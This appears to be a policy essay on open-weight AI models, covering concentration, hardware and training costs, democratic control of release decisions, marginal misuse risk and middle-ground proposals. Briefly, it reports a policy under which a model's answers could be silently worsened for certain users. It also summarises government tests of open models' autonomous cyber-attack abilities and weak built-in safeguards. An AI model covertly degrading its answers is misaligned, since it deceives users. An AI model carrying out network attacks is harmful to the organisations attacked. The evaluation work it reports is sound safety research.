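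Most of these downloads are of small models, however. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and Muse Spark Open has about 2,000 times as many. Thousands of people can make an image generator in a particular style or a tool that sorts documents, but very few can make a model that competes with Claude or GPT. At that level, concentration had already begun to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads. Chinese developers had 17.1% in total, and American developers had 15.8%.

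The Chinese lead grew in 2026. Lambert wrote in October that, without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Even Muse Spark Open was weaker than Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Western companies have since tried to catch up. The French company Mistral published the trillion-parameter Large 4 later in October, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Ergo is the best American open model by Raschka's measure, but it is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

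American companies use the Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Many politicians in Washington see this dependence as a security risk and want American companies to have strong open models made in the United States.

A Chinese developer has less power over these companies than OpenAI has over its customers. It cannot read what they type into a copy on their own servers, raise the price of that copy or switch it off. The companies can also change the model, as the search company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. The developer still chooses the training data and what to build next, and the biases that LeCun worries about stay in the model unless somebody finds and removes them. Users cannot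 easily check for them, because few developers publish their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### The cost of running a model and of training one

To run Muse Spark Open independently, someone who downloads it needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. The model has 816 billion parameters, so it needs 816 GB at one byte per parameter. Meta says two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktops can hold it. Each has up to 512 GB, so the pair has up to 1,024 GB, which leaves 208 GB for everything else the machines must do. At two bytes per parameter, which is more precise, the model needs 1,632 GB and the owner must buy four machines.

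Two machines could run the model fast enough for one person, but not for an office full of users. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so at one byte per parameter the machines must read 42 GB from memory each time. Apple's chip reads 1.2 terabytes a second, which allows at most about 29 tokens a second if the two machines take turns. That is faster than most people read. Apple charged about $9,500 for its earlier 512 GB model in 2025, so a pair probably costs $20,000 or more. A local newspaper could afford that, but most households could not. A larger organization would need a proper server or would pay a company to host the model.

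Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, according to Nagle and Yue. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 460 years and 5,000 chips about a month. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $8 million, or 400 times the price of the two desktop machines. This covers only the final training run, not the failed experiments, the data or the staff.

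Kimi K2.5 was also cheap by frontier standards. Applying the same calculation to Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gives a cost of about $700 million. Meta trained Muse Wonder at a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Publishing weights benefits everyone else greatly by sparing them this expense, but those who can pay for training still decide what to train.

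### Computing power, data and distribution

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accepted that openness lets people inspect, reuse and adapt a model. Their main criticism was that a company's power in AI also rests on computing power, data, skilled labour and a way to reach customers, and that publishing weights redistributes none of these. They added that large companies gain from openness when outsiders improve their tools for free and build products that fit their systems.

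The release of Muse Spark Open supports their argument on several points. Developers can adapt the model with PyTorch, a software framework that Meta created, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) promotes tools for doing so. Developers can download it from Hugging Face or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the largest technology companies can profit from a model they did not have to build. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure, more than named any other obstacle, while only 17% said the models were not good enough.

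The AI Now Institute, a research group that West helps lead, has made a similar argument but is more sympathetic to openness. It says open source can help but is not enough on its own, and that governments should also pay for public computing power and open datasets, enforce competition law, and attach conditions to the money they give AI companies. In Switzerland, a public consortium has tried something like this by training a national model on public supercomputers and publishing the weights, the data and the training code.

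Advocates of openness can reply that people do not need to own a data centre to benefit from a model. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for a language that no company sees a market for. Both are good examples of independence, but they involve small, specialized models, for which computing power matters least.

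The stronger reply is that nobody can take away a model that users hold themselves. An episode in June 2026 tested this. Anthropic released the closed model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and about a week later the US government restricted access to it. Kitson's earlier report described the restriction as a block on foreign users, whereas Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, wrote that Washington had "switched off" the model. Fable 5 had a list price again in Mozilla's August comparison, so even a complete shutdown would have lasted only weeks. Anthropic objected at the time, and Constantin noted that its argument closely resembled the one in the open-weights letter it declined to sign in July.

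The advocates were right about this case. The government cut off customers who had done nothing wrong by dealing with only one company, and it could not have done the same if they had been running a model on their own machines. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 could have used Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had published in April. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so the loss of quality would have been noticeable but bearable.

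But most customers of open models do not run them on their own machines. They pay a hosting company, often an American one, and the US government could give that company the same order. To be safe, a foreign ministry would have to download the weights in advance, the best of which would probably be Chinese, and buy the hardware to run them. The best chips are American, and the US government already restricts who may buy them.

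## Does spreading AI count as letting the public decide about it?

A company can democratize AI by letting more people use it, letting more people help build it, sharing out the profits, or giving more people influence over whether and how anyone builds, uses and shares it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these four meanings because people who argued about the word kept using it to mean different things.

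Open release does a lot to help people use and develop AI. It lowers prices and lets people adapt a model without asking anyone. Emad Mostaque gave this freedom to adapt as a reason for publishing Stability AI's image generator, saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". But weights are only part of what people need to build AI. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year making BLOOM, an open language model that works in 46 languages, and they relied on Hugging Face to coordinate them and on the French government for money. People can also benefit from a system without having access to it. A few pharmaceutical researchers could run an AI that discovers drugs, and patients everywhere could take the medicines, without anyone releasing a tool that can also design poisons.

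Open release does less to share profits. Customers who switch to a free model save money, and start-ups can earn some by building on it, but the developer owes nothing to the people whose writing it trained on. The remedies that Seger and colleagues discuss would work just as well with closed models. They include taxes and a "Windfall Clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits in any year they exceeded, for example, 1% of the world's economic output.

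The two sides disagree about governance, which open release does almost nothing to share. Once a developer publishes a model, many more people can decide what to do with it, but they had no say in whether it was built or published. Mostaque warned against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology in the world. Seger and colleagues point out that he was defending his company's decision to publish its models and did not discuss who should make such a decision.

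They argue that shared governance takes precedence over the other three meanings, because wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it. Democracies restrict some medicines and regulate laboratories that handle dangerous materials, and few people think them less democratic for it. Someone who only means that AI should be available to everyone would do better to say "broad accessibility". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that papers on language processing and machine learning mostly used "democratization" to mean wider access and use, and that 75% of the papers gave no goal for it.

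A liberal could object that democracies don't put every freedom to a vote. A majority has no right to decide which newspapers may print, and LeCun's comparison of AI with the printing press draws on that idea. If a model is like a book, its publisher needs nobody's permission, but if it is more like a medicine or a virus sample, the public has a claim to decide because the model can hurt people who never use it.

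### The decision to publish

The objection to calling open release democratic goes like this:

1. Publishing a dangerous model puts people at risk who never chose to use it, because criminals can download it too.
2. Nobody can undo the publication.
3. The developer alone decides whether to publish.
4. In a democracy, people who face a serious and irreversible risk should have a say in it, usually through the representatives they elect.
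5. A developer who publishes a dangerous model therefore settles a public question without asking the public, however many people then get to use the model.

Open release can also cause harm short of catastrophe. Richard Blumenthal gave an example while chairing a U.S. Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, officially recorded in *Senate Hearing 118-108*. A group had taken Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open image generator, and made a version specifically for producing sexual images of people without their consent. The people in those images had no part in the decision to publish the model. CFG, a European think tank, says developers make such decisions solely on their own judgement, with no shared standards to guide them. Meta's shifts in policy fit that description.

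Amodei testified at the same hearing, a week after Meta released Llama 2. He said that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." LeCun attacked this testimony in November 2026, but the full testimony was much milder than his account of it. Amodei said that open source speeds up most sciences, that there was room for small and medium-sized open models, and that the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited". He worried about larger ones because he expected AI to be able to help with biological attacks within two or three years.

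But his point was about control, and the public does not control a model that stays under Anthropic's control. Bengio added an argument about consent, writing in June 2023 that a big, diverse group of people should help decide which AI systems to develop and what safety checks to run (*FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*). A year later he accepted that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety, since researchers needed the models and they were not yet powerful enough to be catastrophic. But he thought somebody would eventually have to decide which models were too dangerous to release openly. He asked whether that should be "CEOs of companies or democratically chosen governments", and thought the answer was obvious to anyone who believes in democracy (*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*).

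Who should decide about a model is less obvious once it crosses a border. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open models as a shared international concern, because the risks spread everywhere once the weights are released. No single government represents everyone affected. Chinese companies make the best open models, and neither American nor French voters can stop them from publishing. Amodei accepts that this limits his own plan for testing models before release. He wrote in Anthropic's July 2026 statement that the tests would have to be global and include China, which he thought possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

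Irreversibility is also a problem for Ng. In the April 2023 talk he said that governments can shut down companies' servers, a strong defence that they lack against an escaped pathogen. But he also praised the release of LLaMA, whose leaked weights were already beyond the reach of any such order. Governments could still order hosting companies to stop running an open model. Removing it from download sites would also be a significant barrier to casual misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a determined group could keep its copy and run it on its own machines. Ng's safeguard therefore works for closed models, but he would need another for a dangerous open one.

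### Whether closed models are any more democratic

Keeping a model closed is also a decision that affects people who never agreed to it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic backed down after researchers protested, but Konwinski thinks the episode shows how a company that controls access to the best technology can start to see itself as the technology's governor. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they use. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property.

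Unlike Anthropic's policy, a release cannot be reversed. But secrecy may have permanent effects too. A company or state that used a closed model to gain a large enough lead might be impossible to dislodge, and the public would not have agreed to that either.

Giving the decision to governments also has dangers. Closed-model companies stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open models, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of regulation share some of this distrust. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that agencies often become captives of the industries they oversee, and he wanted citizens to be able to sue as a check on them. Bengio warned that a country with power over superhuman AI might stop being a democracy, so he wanted several countries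 to do the research together. Leaving the decision to government also doesn't help people who live under a dictatorship, where an open model from abroad may be the only one the censors don't control.

Users of open models also have a power that voters lack. If they dislike how a model behaves, they can examine it, change it or switch to another without persuading a majority. But people harmed by someone else's use of a model don't have this power. For example, a hospital can't opt out of a model that criminals used to lock its records.

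The law can still protect the hospital. Breaking into its computers is a crime whatever software the intruder uses, and Howard wants governments to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Stuart Russell suggested at the hearing that developers might also be liable. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, he said, a warning on the packet would not free it from responsibility for a bomb. These approaches work well when the harm is limited and the police can find the culprit. They are harder to apply when strangers have modified a model several times, because it is unclear who should be held responsible. Punishment afterwards is also poor protection against an attack that kills thousands.

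### How much danger open models add

The argument so far depends on how dangerous the models are. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues defined marginal risk as the misuse that open models add beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already make possible. This is a better comparison than the one in many warnings about open release, which compare it with a world where criminals have no other tools.

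*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes their six-step method. Someone who fears that open models will help hackers would first specify the attack, then work out how easy it is without open models and how well existing defences stop it. Next they would show how much risk open weights add, assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. They thought the marginal risk was low when people used AI to find software flaws automatically, but they expected it to change as models and defences improved.

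It has changed most in cybersecurity, where open models now trail closed ones by only four to seven months. That estimate comes from tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2026 on two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. The models' own safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. A full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

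UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed reports that the agencies still judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it network access. That is a real danger, but AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

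Both sides can use these results. The most capable hacking models are closed, so open release has not given criminals the best tools. But the developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and block the attacker. AISI describes the misuse risk from a dangerous open model as "persistent and irreversible". AISI also sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and the gap has narrowed.

There is less evidence from actual misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for safety assurances before powerful open releases, acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against taking this as proof of safety. It is still some evidence of safety, given how many people have downloaded these models. Attackers also don't need open weights. Semafor cites reporting by *The New York Times* that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI to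 plan attacks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, gives weight to both sides and describes some progress on protecting open models. Leaving harmful material out of a model's training data can make the model ten times more resistant to later tampering than defences added after training, though it may also lose useful abilities. It is still uncertain how well any of these protections work outside the laboratory. Closed models are not perfectly safe either, because somebody could steal their weights, although no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

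Marginal risk is the right way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a long series of them. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises the risk of some attack by no more than 5% over what is already available. Twenty models in a row could each add 5% and pass, leaving the risk at 2.65 times its starting level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly, and recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk before measuring what each release adds. No experiment can show how much risk a society ought to tolerate, so the public still has that to decide after experts have measured the risks.

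### What the public says

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. This is evidence against the idea that the public mainly wants more AI sooner, but it shows little about what people think of open release. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want companies to keep dangerous weights private, or may want ordinary people to have their own copies before a few companies own everything. Pollsters asking about open release would first have to explain what weights are, and their explanation would influence the answers.

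Even a perfect poll would not be a decision, because respondents don't have to choose between detailed policies or accept the drawbacks of their choice, and nobody has to act on the result. Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies as one alternative. Organizers choose people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them access to experts and ask them to deliberate. The aim is for everyone to accept the process as fair, even if some dislike the result.

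AI companies have tried something similar by asking members of the public what rules an AI should follow. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these efforts, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as promising first steps. But the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Meta did not let such a forum decide whether to publish Llama or whether to keep Muse Spark closed.

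### Proposals between the two sides

Few people want every model open or every model closed. Seger told the Carnegie Council that the dispute is often only about whether the most capable models should be open. Amodei in his testimony and Bengio in his essays, for example, both accept open release for models that are not dangerous.

One proposal is therefore to restrict only models above a certain level of danger. Advocates of openness would get most of what they want, because universities, start-ups and hobbyists could publish less dangerous models without permission. Their critics would get a limit that developers could not set for themselves. That limit would be hard to keep up to date. Bengio told the Senate that the government's definition of a dangerous system would have to keep changing, and it could become stricter or looser as attackers and defenders improved. A milder version would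 delay the release of a dangerous model until defenders had time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. This would somewhat slow open-source developers, who value speed, and would not help against dangers that take many years to fix.

Mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, which Anthropic supports, is a compromise between advocates and critics of open release. Open weights would not be a reason to ban a model, but a developer would not be entitled to take the irreversible step of releasing them on its own authority. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested versions it had deliberately trained to be more dangerous, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the results itself. For the public to have a say, an accountable authority would have to set the threshold and have the power to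 refuse a release.

Publicly funded open models would involve the public earlier, in deciding what to build. BLOOM and the Swiss national model show that governments can pay for open AI, and LAION petitioned for the same on a much larger scale. Open-source advocates would get models that no company owns, and their critics would get oversight by elected politicians of at least some development. Bengio wants public laboratories too, but with less openness. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* suggests a network of them, and he told the Senate that some research on defences against dangerous AI should stay secret. Public laboratories could not stop a private company from publishing a dangerous model. They would also have to choose which of their own models to release, but voters could remove the politicians responsible for that choice.
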